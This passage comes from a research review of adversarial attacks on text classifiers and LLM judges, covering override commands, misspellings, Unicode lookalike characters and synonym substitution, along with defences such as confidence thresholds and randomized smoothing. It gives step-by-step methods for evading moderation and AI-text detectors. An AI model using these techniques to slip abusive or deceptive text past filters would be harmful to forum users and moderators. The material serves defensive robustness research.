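Neither team varied the task, the search and the attacker's share of the input one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. Lan and colleagues tested 30 model configurations on text and found that their relative robustness varied with the task and the type of attack. Neither 3.5% nor 92% is therefore a sound estimate of Jev's general failure rate. The forum is closer to Hu and colleagues' experiment, because the user writes the whole comment that the question is about.

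### Confidence thresholds

Developers can limit a model's mistakes by having the software act only on answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person. The threshold needs testing even when nobody is attacking. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, had Jev sort messages into 77 categories. Jev's answers were right 97.5% of the time when its confidence was 1.0, but only 44% when it was between 0.6 and 0.7.

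Hu and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.8 to Choice and Score questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. When they sent the unedited questions again, 99.4% of the answers stayed above the threshold, and none of those was wrong. Under attack, only 58.7% stayed above it, and 23.5% of those were wrong, so 13.8% of attacked requests led to a wrong automatic decision.

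The other 41.3% went to a person. This prevents a wrong automatic decision, but it also helps an attacker who wants to overwhelm the forum's moderators.

The threshold was much better at stopping wrong answers caused by synonyms than those caused by commands. Among answers that remained above 0.8, the share that were wrong was 0.9% after synonym edits, 10.0% after character edits, 81.6% after flawed arguments and 98.1% after override commands. Wording changes that flipped the answer generally left Jev with low confidence, while arguments and commands often produced wrong answers with high confidence.

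Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the error rate among answers the software acted on from 23.5% to 7.9%, but the software could then handle only 37.7% of attacked requests automatically. These figures may still be too favourable, because the search stopped soon after it found a wrong answer, whereas a real attacker might keep looking for a more confident one.

After Wu and Lim's adaptive attack, Jev chose the attacker's tool with a confidence of 0.7 or more in only one of the 510 cases. But their attacks rarely changed Jev's choice at all, so the result is weak evidence of how a confidence threshold would perform against the stronger attacks in JevAdvBench.

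### Models that compare vectors

Hu and colleagues also tested the edits they had developed against Jev, unchanged, on eight open typed decision models. Depending on the model, the edits turned 34.0% to 51.7% of correct decisions into wrong ones. The two lowest rates were for embedding models, which represent texts as vectors and choose the answer whose vector best matches the input's.

One of them, jevhome-E, is a bi-encoder, meaning that it encodes each text separately before comparing them. The other, CLM, also chooses by similarity, but it has 8 billion parameters and is much larger than BERT. A cross-encoder such as jevhome-ettin reads the texts together, so the words in one can affect how the network processes the other.

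| | Jev | jevhome-ettin | jevhome-E | CLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 92.9% | 64.7% | 48.5% | 51.3% |
| Success of commands | 76.6% | 77.2% | 44.0% | 48.9% |
| Success of arguments and added context | 67.5% | 90.9% | 57.5% | 54.4% |
| Success of near-miss options | 8.3% | 48.7% | 83.9% | 60.6% |

The row for commands combines three methods, including a weaker one that puts the command in the description of an answer option. That is why Jev's figure is below the 92.0% for override commands alone.

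Commands worked less often on the two embedding models, probably in part because of how these models choose an answer. The researchers had not adapted the attacks to them, which would tend to lower the success rate, but they had not adapted the attacks to the cross-encoder either, and commands succeeded there 77.2% of the time. Hu and colleagues say the embedding models don't follow instructions. A command still changes the vector and can produce a wrong answer, but not necessarily the one the attacker wants. Targeted attacks made CLM choose the attacker's option 24.3% of the time, compared with 64.5% for Jev.

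The embedding models had more trouble with near-miss options, which are wrong answers that differ from the correct one in a single detail. Nearly identical descriptions tend to have similar vectors, so a model that relies on similarity has difficulty telling them apart. The exact rates are uncertain because only 67 near-miss edits passed the review and the embedding models got many of the original questions wrong.

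A forum user could not add near-miss options because the operator writes the list. The risk is greater when the options come from outsiders. For example, a shopping agent might choose between products whose sellers wrote the descriptions.

The embedding models' lower attack success rates don't make them better replacements, because the models answered only about half the questions correctly without any attack, and the rates exclude the questions they got wrong. Under attack, Jev still gave the right answer 53.8% of the time, slightly more often than either embedding model did without an attack. The comparison favours Jev because many of the reference answers came from Jev. The attacked and unattacked figures also cover somewhat different sets of questions.

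Another pair of open models offers some evidence about the effect of writing text. StartLux 4B-Instant answers directly, while StartLux 4B-AutoThink can write out its reasoning first when it is unsure. Commands succeeded 64.9% of the time against 4B-Instant and 7.5 percentage points more often against AutoThink. Other kinds of attack were no more effective overall against AutoThink. The written reasoning may not be the only cause of the increase, because AutoThink had also received extra reinforcement learning, although a similar training stage made no difference to the robustness of another model, decider-2b.

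## Changing characters to mislead a classifier

An encoder classifier can't carry out a command, so an attacker has to change the tokens the classifier receives to make it assign the wrong label. Misspelling a word is an easy way to do this, because readers usually still recognise the word.

### One misspelt word in a film review

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, describe a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It correctly labelled "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" as positive. Swapping two letters to make "beuatiful" changed the label to negative.

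The tokenizer explains much of this. BERT's vocabulary contains about 30,000 tokens, and common words such as "beautiful" have their own tokens. The tokenizer splits any other string into shorter pieces. Three methods of changing characters are common, and the splits below illustrate how each one works. The exact pieces depend on the model's vocabulary.

| Method | Models | How it splits a word | Possible split of "beuatiful" |
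|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | BERT | Takes the longest piece that matches the start of the word, then repeats this with the rest | be, ua, ti, ful |
| Byte-pair encoding | RoBERTa, ModernBERT | Starts with single characters or bytes and joins neighbours in an order learned from training text | be, u, a, tiful |
| Unigram | XLM-R, DeBERTa-v3 | Chooses the split whose pieces have the highest combined probability | be, ua, tiful |

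Byte-pair encoding might start building "beautiful" by joining "a" and "u", then "be" and "au". In "beuatiful" the "a" and "u" are swapped, so the tokenizer never forms "au" or any longer piece that includes it. A unigram tokenizer compares ways of splitting the whole word by multiplying the probabilities of the pieces. If "be", "ua" and "tiful" have probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, the product is 10⁻⁹. Splitting "ua" into "u" (0.005) and "a" (0.01) would lower the product to 5 × 10⁻¹¹, so the tokenizer keeps "ua" together.

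All three methods remove the token for "beautiful". Fine-tuning probably linked that token to praise, because the word appears in many positive reviews, whereas "be" and "ua" occur in all kinds of words. The extra pieces also push the rest of the review into later positions. The encoder therefore computes a different h(x), in which "downbeat" and "darkness" may count for more. If the positive score is 0.8 above the negative score before the change and 0.5 below it afterward, the probability that the review is positive falls from 0.69 to 0.38.

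To find out how often this works, Pruthi and colleagues wrote a program that tried every possible single edit to a review until the label changed. It could swap, delete or insert letters, or replace a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard. It did not change the first or last letter of any word, very common words, or words of fewer than four letters. To try two edits, it kept the single edit that had lowered the model's confidence most and searched for a second.

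| Accuracy on film reviews | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level model | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Character-level model | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| BERT | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

With one well-chosen edit per review, BERT misclassified about half of the reviews it had previously classified correctly. But people still recognized the original sentiment in 48 of 50 edited reviews, compared with 49 of 50 unedited ones.

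BERT was the most accurate model before the attack, but a single edit made it less accurate than the much simpler word-level model. The word-level model has one token for all unknown words, so nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" produces the same input, and trying more of them gains the attacker little. BERT's tokenizer turns different misspellings into different sequences, and each gives the attacker another chance to change the prediction. For "beautiful", the program's rules allow six swaps and seven deletions, but about 200 insertions. Insertions were also the most damaging kind of edit, reducing BERT's accuracy to 46.2%, while swaps reduced it to 64.1%.

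### Using gradients to choose a character

An attacker who tries every edit must run the model once for each. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) showed in *HotFlip* that white-box access lets an attacker avoid most of that work. They attacked a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics.

The classifier represents each character as a list with one entry for every character in its alphabet. The entry for the character that is present is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing character a with character b therefore lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. HotFlip estimates the effect on the loss J as

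change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

Here x(a) and x(b) are the entries for the old and new characters at that position. If the derivative is 0.2 for the old character and 1.1 for the new one, the estimated increase in loss is 0.9. A higher loss means the model gives the correct label a lower probability, so HotFlip picks the replacement with the largest estimated increase.

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the derivatives for every character at every position. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, testing each replacement separately would take about 14,000 forward passes.

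The formula gives only an estimate, because it assumes that the loss changes in a straight line between one character and another. The best single replacement may also be a poor start for a combination of several. HotFlip therefore keeps the ten most promising versions of the text at each step and calculates new gradients for each.

In one story, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the classifier's label from world news (57% probability) to science and technology (95%). HotFlip's success rate on the full test set was 98%. In a smaller test, it changed about 4% of a story's characters on average. People sorting the stories had a median accuracy of 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered versions.

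Ebrahimi and colleagues also looked at how single edits changed the model's representation of a word. After they changed "local" to "loral", the closest word in the model's vocabulary was "moral", and "local" was not among the nearest few.

HotFlip's character formula doesn't transfer directly to BERT, which has gradients for tokens but not for letters. Changing one letter can also change several tokens. But someone with BERT's weights could use the gradients to find the words that matter most and then test misspellings of them.

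### Finding the important words from outputs alone

An attacker without the weights can find the important words by removing them one at a time. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced a program called DeepWordBug that does this. One of its scoring methods replaces a word with the "unknown" token and measures how far the model's confidence falls:

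importance of a word = F(text) − F(text with the word replaced)

F is the probability that the model assigns to its original label. Suppose a model is 95% confident that a review is negative. If its confidence falls to 40% without "weak" and to 93% without "plot", the words score 0.55 and 0.02, so DeepWordBug would misspell "weak" first.

On Amazon product reviews, DeepWordBug reduced a word-level model's accuracy from 95.5% to 36.2%. Misspelling randomly chosen words reduced it only to 93.9%, so nearly all of the effect came from choosing which words to misspell. But the program could misspell up to 30 words in reviews that averaged 83 words. Most readers would notice that many errors, even if they still understood the review.

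*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) needed far fewer changes. It deletes each word in turn to measure its importance, then tries five edits on each of the most important words and keeps whichever lowers the model's confidence most. The edits include adding a space, deleting a letter and replacing a letter with a similar-looking symbol.

TextBugger tests its attack on commercial sentiment analysis services, using film reviews that average 216 words. The attack succeeded every time against Amazon's service while changing 1.2% of the words, or two or three per review. Against Google's, it succeeded 70.1% of the time and changed 1.9% of the words. These figures don't measure misspelling alone, because one of the attack's five kinds of edit replaces the whole word with a similar one. They also apply to the services as they were in 2018.

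### Characters that look the same

Misspellings are at least visible. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied changes that a reader can't see at all.

Computers store each character as a number, and Unicode is the standard that assigns the numbers. The Latin letter "a" is number 97, while a Cyrillic letter that looks the same is number 1072. Most fonts draw the two identically, but a tokenizer works from the numbers. Boucher and colleagues describe four ways in which the text on the screen can differ from the text that a model receives:

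- Lookalike characters, or homoglyphs, replace ordinary letters. A familiar word then becomes a series of rare tokens or a single "unknown" token.
- Invisible characters take up no space on the screen but can break a word into pieces.
- Direction controls, which exist so that people can mix languages such as English and Arabic, can display characters in a different order from the one in which the computer stores them. The model receives the stored order.
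- Deletion controls, such as backspace, can hide characters from the reader without removing them from the model's input.

The researchers searched for effective changes by sending each model a few hundred versions of each text and using only its outputs. With five changes, up to 79.2% of attempts produced the chosen label on a small relative of BERT that sorts messages into six emotions. The success rate reached 80.0% on a RoBERTa model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. However, about a third of the attempts on RoBERTa would have succeeded without any changes, because one of the three target labels was always the correct one.

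When the attacker could see only RoBERTa's final label, the success rate was still 79.6%. Hiding a classifier's scores from the forum's users would therefore do little to stop this kind of attack.

Invisible characters had no effect on the emotion model. Boucher and colleagues suggest that its tokenizer ignored them or that its training data included them. If software discards these characters before classification, an attacker can't use them.

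Lookalike characters are harder to deal with. *Data interference* (2025) points out that they are widespread on social media, where people use them for decorative lettering. A forum that flagged every unusual character as an attack would raise false alarms, so its software would have to convert lookalikes to ordinary letters without damaging text in other languages.

### How newer tests compare

Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, fine-tuned several encoders on correctly spelled film reviews and then added random typing errors to the test reviews. One of the encoders, PIXEL-base, has no tokenizer and instead reads an image of the text.

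| Model | Input | No added typos | 10% typo rate | 40% typo rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | WordPiece | 92.3% | 87.5% | 73.5% |
| Multilingual BERT | WordPiece | 90.2% | 86.7% | 78.4% |
| RoBERTa | Byte-pair encoding | 93.9% | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| XLM-R | Unigram | 92.8% | 89.9% | 81.1% |
| PIXEL-base | Image | 85.5% | 85.1% | 82.6% |

At the highest typo rate, the typos made BERT's token sequences 29.8% longer but hardly changed the length of PIXEL-base's input. PIXEL-base also lost much less accuracy than BERT, which suggests that tokenization is part of the problem. But RoBERTa, which also uses subword tokens, was more accurate than PIXEL-base at every typo rate, so its training evidently made up for much of that weakness.

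We can't tell from the table which tokenizer is best, because the models also differ in their training data and methods. Even the two WordPiece models lost quite different amounts of accuracy. Reading text as images isn't an easy fix either. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned PIXEL-base ten times on the same reviews, two runs reached only about 68% accuracy.

Random typos do much less damage than edits chosen by an attacker. BERT was still right 73.5% of the time at the 40% typo rate, but in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment a single chosen edit reduced its accuracy to 45.8%. The two experiments trained BERT somewhat differently, but the gap is large. An operator who tests a classifier only with random typos will probably overestimate how well it resists an attacker.

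An edit's effect also depends on which word it changes. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) found that typing errors in informative words harmed BERT's performance most. Random errors often land on words that hardly affect the label.

In *Modeling the Attack* (2025), researchers trained ModernBERT, a newer encoder, on altered examples and then tested it as a detector of AI-written text. They reported an AUROC of about 0.998 for simple character edits and 0.967 for lookalike characters. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen AI-written text higher than a randomly chosen human one, so both results look excellent.

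When the researchers limited the false-alarm rate to 1%, the detector did much worse on a mixture of character edits and caught 59.3% of the AI-written texts. That figure is more relevant to the forum, which can tolerate few false alarms.

Lookalike characters remain effective against older encoders too. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), they reduced the rate at which a RoBERTa-based detector identified AI-written text from 100% to 59%.

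### Whether LLM judges have the same weakness

Most LLMs also split text into subword tokens, so a misspelling changes their input in much the same way. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open LLMs on identifying what a user wanted from a short request. Among the 28 models that were reasonably accurate on clean text, random typos lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 26 percentage points.

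Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate model on clean text, lost almost nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost the least. The test used only one random set of typos on 500 requests, so the exact ranking may not hold. But the spread is wide enough that an operator can't assume an LLM judge that is accurate on clean text will stay accurate on misspelled text.

Larger models can do much better. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), which reviews earlier research on misspellings, describes GPT-4 as the most resilient of the models tested and close to human ability.

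LLMs probably learn to handle misspellings during training, when they learn to predict the next token in huge amounts of text, much of it misspelt. They predict better if they can identify the word the writer meant. A large model can often recover "beautiful" from "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful" because it has learned from many similar errors and can use the rest of the sentence.

BERT also learned to use context, because its original training required it to fill in missing words. But it is much smaller, and fine-tuning on clean reviews does little to improve this ability. If the token for "beautiful" is enough to predict a positive label, the model can reach a low loss by relying on that token. The difference between using context to recognize a misspelled word and matching learned tokens is therefore a matter of degree.

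Edits chosen by an attacker can still mislead a model that handles ordinary typos well. For example, Hu and colleagues' character edits misled Jev about a quarter of the time. Unicode changes can also affect LLM judges, because a judge receives the stored characters, not the text as it appears on screen.

An LLM judge that can work out what a misspelt word means may also follow a misspelt command, including one that a keyword filter in front of it misses. An encoder classifier avoids this drawback.

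## Replacing words with synonyms

A spellchecker can repair many misspelt words before the text reaches a classifier, but it can't help when every word is spelled correctly. In synonym substitution, an attacker swaps words for near-equivalents until the classifier's label changes. The attacker hopes readers will still understand the text the same way, but researchers disagree about how often they do.

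### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that many later studies use as a baseline. TextFooler needs the classifier's scores but not its weights.

A classifier might give the film review "A dull script wastes a gifted cast" a 0.92 probability of being negative. All scores in this example are invented.

TextFooler first scores each word's importance much as DeepWordBug does, by deleting the word and measuring how much the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the label, TextFooler also adds the increase in the new label's probability to the score.

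| Deleted word | Probability of "negative" afterward | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| wastes | 0.41 | 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 |
| dull | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| script | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| cast | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| gifted | 0.96 | −0.04 |

Removing "wastes" changes the label to positive and raises the probability of "positive" from 0.08 to 0.59. This increase is the second 0.51. TextFooler ignores "a" and other very common words because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

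TextFooler then looks for replacements for "wastes", the most important word. It takes up to 50 neighbours from a set of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart. It rejects any that are a different part of speech. It puts each of the others into the review and uses a separate model, a sentence encoder, to measure how similar the new sentence is to the old one. Suppose the minimum similarity is 0.88.

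| Candidate for "wastes" | Part of speech | Sentence similarity | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| garbage | Noun (rejected) | | |
| spends | Verb | 0.80 (rejected) | |
| squanders | Verb | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| misuses | Verb | 0.91 | 0.66 |

Neither of the remaining candidates changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "misuses", which lowers the probability most, and moves on to "dull". Suppose that "drab" now gives a probability of 0.57, "muted" 0.47 and "subdued" 0.44. Both "muted" and "subdued" change the label. When several candidates succeed, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, which here is "muted".

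The finished review reads "A muted script misuses a gifted cast", and the classifier labels it positive. The attack took 13 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and five for the candidates that passed the checks. Most readers would still call the review negative, although "muted" is milder criticism than "dull".

As with DeepWordBug, most of the drop in accuracy comes from how the attack ranks words. On film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words (three or four per review). When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

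The rarity of the new words helps explain why the label changes. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared the words that TextFooler removed from news stories with the words it put in. The median removed word appeared 736 times in the classifier's training data, and the median substitute 18 times. Of the removed words, 67% were most typical of the story's correct topic, compared with 25% of the substitutes. The classifier had seen few examples of the new words during fine-tuning, and many of those came from stories on other topics.

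### Letting BERT propose the words

TextFooler's list of neighbours for a word is the same in every sentence, so it might replace "poor" with "broke" in "The restaurant service was poor" (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020, *BAE*). Garg and Ramakrishnan's program, also called BAE, hides the word to be replaced and uses BERT, a masked language model trained to fill in missing words, to generate candidates for the gap.

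BERT's candidates fit the sentence but may not mean the same thing as the original word. If BAE hides the last word of "the food was good", BERT may produce "bad". BAE therefore also checks part of speech and sentence similarity. It can also insert words next to important ones, which TextFooler can't do.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word in place while BERT predicts replacements. In the paper's example, "I like the cat", BERT could just as plausibly predict "dog" if "cat" were masked, but with "cat" visible its predictions tend to be closer in meaning. This is also faster, because one pass through BERT gives candidates for every position. The method ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, and it removes known antonyms when the task is sentiment classification.

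The next table gives their results for both programs against fine-tuned BERT classifiers.

| Texts (average length) | Accuracy before attack | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack | Words changed (TextFooler / BERT-Attack) | Queries (TextFooler / BERT-Attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (215 words) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1% / 4.4% | 1,134 / 454 |
| Yelp reviews of businesses (157) | 95.6% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 12.8% / 4.1% | 743 / 273 |
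| News topics (43) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 22.0% / 15.4% | 357 / 213 |
| Fake news (885) | 97.8% | 19.3% | 15.5% | 11.7% / 1.1% | 4,403 / 1,558 |

BERT-Attack was more effective on all four tasks while changing fewer words and sending fewer queries. It changed 4.1% of the words in Yelp reviews, which is only six or seven words in an average review.

When BAE could only replace words, it reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 85.3% to 44.1%. When it could also insert them, accuracy fell to 19.2%. Garg and Ramakrishnan also ran TextFooler on these reviews and reduced BERT's accuracy to 30.7%, whereas Jin and colleagues reported 11.5%. The two teams trained their own classifiers and may have used different similarity thresholds, so an after-attack accuracy is hard to interpret without the settings.

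Attacks can also be easier in one direction than the other, which the averages don't show. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler could easily make the fake-news classifier label a real article fake, but had much more trouble making it label a fake one real. If the same held for abuse classifiers, a forum user could trigger false alarms more easily than hide an insult, but an operator would have to measure each direction separately to find out.

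### What the attacker needs to see

All three programs rank words by small changes in the classifier's score. A forum user who sees only whether a comment appears can't calculate that ranking, so hiding the scores offers more protection here than it did against the Unicode changes that Boucher and colleagues tested. The protection is incomplete because some later programs, such as TextHoaxer and TextHacker, need only the final label (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026, *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*).

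An attacker could instead use a substitute model, but synonym attacks on long film reviews transferred only moderately well between models. BERT-Large correctly labelled 86% of the reviews that BERT-Attack had altered to fool base BERT, and base BERT correctly labelled 71% of those that had fooled BERT-Large. An operator who deploys a public detector unchanged loses this protection.

### Whether the meaning survives

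These programs' inventors tested the output on small groups of people and reported good results. Two judges gave 92% of TextFooler's film reviews the same label as the originals, but those reviews had fooled an older type of network, not BERT. For BERT-Attack, three annotators labelled 85% of the altered film reviews correctly, compared with 91% of the originals.

Hauser and colleagues disagreed, arguing that the attacks succeed mainly by giving the classifier poor text. They ran TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS, which takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, against BERT classifiers for news topics and Yelp reviews. They then collected 100 word swaps from each program, with about 11 words of context, and showed crowd workers the original and altered fragments side by side. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, with 5 meaning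 "somewhat agree". Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps averaged above 5.

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every swap in it was valid. They estimated the share of valid attacks as

P(valid) = p(1)·q + p(2)·q² + p(3)·q³ + …

Here q is the share of swaps that preserve meaning, and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words. If q is 0.24, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid with one swap, 5.8% with two, and 1.4% with three. With a minimum rating of 5, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's were valid, with the other two programs in between. Their claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning comes from these figures.

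The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but think the assumption makes the attacks look better than they are, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several odd words than a text with one. The error could also go the other way, because some sentences may offer good synonyms for every important word and others for none. If good and bad swaps were completely separated in this way, the valid share for TextFooler could be as high as 24%, but at least three quarters of the attacks would still fail this test.

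*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) found similar problems by looking up the words. PWWS replaced 26,600 words in news stories, but only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the word's sense in the story, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense. For example, in a review that says "I highly recommend it", "commend" would fit, but "urge" is a synonym for another sense of "recommend".

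The other programs' candidate lists were worse. Among 30 candidates for a word, TextFooler's word vectors supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms with the right sense. BERT supplied 0.08 when the word was hidden and 0.14 when it was visible. This test is strict because it accepts only words that WordNet lists together. A program can also pick the best candidates from a poor list. One of BERT-Attack's successful swaps replaced "story" with "plot" in a hostile film review, which hardly changes the meaning.

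TextFooler's similarity check is weaker than it looks because it compares the new sentence after each swap with the previous version, not with the original, so the text can drift a little further each time. In the invented review, the version with "muted" had to resemble only the version that already contained "misuses". When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news stories and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

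### Whether the harmful function survives

An attacker may not need to preserve the meaning. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that security research should follow the goals of real attackers instead of developing impractical methods. Someone who posts an insult on the forum needs it to get past the classifier and still insult the person who reads it. Clumsy wording or a changed detail doesn't matter to the attacker.

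On this view, the right test is whether the change is label-preserving, meaning that a careful reader would still give the text its original label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran such a test with 378 people. They used nine attacks against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to alter film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Participants read original and altered reviews, labelled each positive or negative, and judged whether a computer had altered it.

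The next table puts their results beside the ratings that Hauser and colleagues collected for individual swaps.

| Texts | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected a computer | Swaps rated as preserving meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 24% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 7% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 3% |

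The two studies rank the four programs in the same order but support different conclusions about TextFooler. By the stricter standard, only about 4% of its successful attacks were valid. Yet readers identified the sentiment of the reviews it altered almost as often as that of the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. TextFooler turned about 87% of BERT's correct decisions on short film reviews into errors. If one in ten of those altered reviews had lost its original sentiment, label-preserving attacks would still have turned 78% of the correct decisions into errors.

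BAE does badly by either standard. Random guessing between two labels would be right half the time, so 55.4% means that many of its reviews had lost or reversed their sentiment. If an attack replaces "good" with "bad" and the classifier then answers "negative", the classifier is correct. Garg and Ramakrishnan reported that readers labelled about 85% of BAE's replacements correctly. Dyrmishi and colleagues used many more readers and had no attack of their own to promote, so their figure deserves more weight, although the reason for the gap isn't clear.

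Some of BAE's changes fool the classifier while keeping the review readable and its meaning intact. The version of BAE that both replaces and inserts words changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. BERT also labeled TextFooler's version negative, but that version, "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", is ungrammatical and hard to understand.

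Whether clumsy wording matters depends on what the attacker wants. An awkward insult can still hurt, but a phishing email has to win the reader's trust, and Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that strange vocabulary could give it away. Readers suspected that a computer had changed the text in about 60% of all the altered reviews, compared with 21% of the originals. But they had been told to look for such changes, and someone skimming an inbox would probably notice less.

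The reply to Hauser and colleagues is therefore right about the standard, at least for abuse, but its defense works for only some programs. Its evidence also comes from film and business reviews. A review usually expresses its sentiment in several places, so the sentiment can remain clear after a few bad swaps. An abusive comment may depend on a single word, and replacing that word with a rare one could remove the insult along with the classifier's evidence for it.

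### Success rates under stricter rules

Another way to settle the dispute is to restrict the attack to closer synonyms and measure how often it still works. Hauser and colleagues did this with TextFooler, always comparing the altered text with the original. The word similarity in the table is the cosine of the angle between two word vectors, so it is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

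| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on news | Success on Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

These rates are far below the original 85% and 90%, but not close to zero. They may understate the risk, because high thresholds exclude some swaps that readers would accept. Label checks similarly reduced the success of synonym attacks in Hu and colleagues' tests of Jev.

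Hauser and colleagues also claimed that a simple defence could reduce attack success to below 5%, even under TextFooler's original, looser rules. The defence replaces many of the important words in each training text with random neighbours and trains BERT on both the original and altered texts. When a new text arrives, a post-processing step makes eight copies, replaces 40% of the words in each copy with random neighbours, skipping very common words, and adds up BERT's scores for the copies. An attack usually depends on a few carefully chosen words, and the random replacements remove many of them.

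| BERT classifier | TextFooler's success on news | TextFooler's success on Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Extra training only | 52.4% | 29.8% |
| Extra training and post-processing | 3.9% | 4.4% |

The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by less than one percentage point. Post-processing without the extra training worked less well and reduced accuracy on news from 94.6% to 87.9%. The success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack also fell below 5%, but Hauser and colleagues had first restricted those programs to closer synonyms, which by itself cut BERT-Attack's success rate on news from 79% to 21%.

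The main weakness is that Hauser and colleagues did not attack the finished defence. They used TextFooler to find words that fooled BERT alone, then checked whether post-processing reversed the result. A real attacker would query the whole system and look for words that survive the random replacements. The researchers expected this to be difficult but did not test it. The randomness also means that the same comment can get different verdicts, so an attacker could keep posting it in the hope that it passes. This loses the consistency that Lakera counts among the advantages of a classifier. The defence also needs eight passes through the network per comment instead of one. Training on attacked texts or using methods with mathematical guarantees would avoid the randomness.

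### A genetic search for better combinations

TextFooler replaces one word at a time and never revisits earlier swaps, so it can miss combinations of swaps that work only together. Singh and colleagues tried to find such combinations with a genetic algorithm called GAversary.

The program starts with a set of altered versions of a text, each with up to five random swaps. It scores every version by how close the classifier is to changing its label and favours the best ones as parents. To create a new version, it takes each swap from either parent with probability one half. It then picks another word at random, looks for replacements that fit the four words on either side, and uses the one that moves the classifier's score furthest. It repeats this until the label changes or it reaches its limit.

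Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and A2T, an attack that uses gradients to rank the words. The figures below are for BERT.

| | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: accuracy after attack (84.2% before) | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| Film reviews: words changed | 13.7% | 12.0% | 20.7% |
| Film reviews: queries | 63 | 18 | 133 |
| News: accuracy after attack (95.1% before) | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |

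GAversary did the most damage but also changed the most words. It doesn't restrict replacements by part of speech or similarity, and Singh and colleagues give examples of its output without measuring how people label it. Some of its swaps are reasonable, such as "emphatic" for "powerful", but it also replaced "the" with "per". All three programs sometimes changed names, such as replacing Melbourne with another Australian city. This changes the facts of a news story even if its topic stays the same.

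In 2019, TextFooler had already reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on the same short film reviews and 12.5% on the same news collection, and it changed fewer words in the reviews. The study by Singh and colleagues therefore doesn't show that attacks have become stronger since then. The comparison is rough because they didn't run TextFooler themselves and the two studies used different classifiers and settings.

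### Whether newer encoders are harder to mislead

BERT was somewhat harder to attack than earlier networks. On short film reviews, TextFooler turned 96% of an older convolutional network's correct decisions into errors, compared with 87% of BERT's, and it needed fewer queries against the convolutional network. GAversary's rates on similar reviews were 92% and 77%. BERT's pretraining on large amounts of text probably helped, which gives some reason to expect that encoders with more or better pretraining will be harder still to attack.

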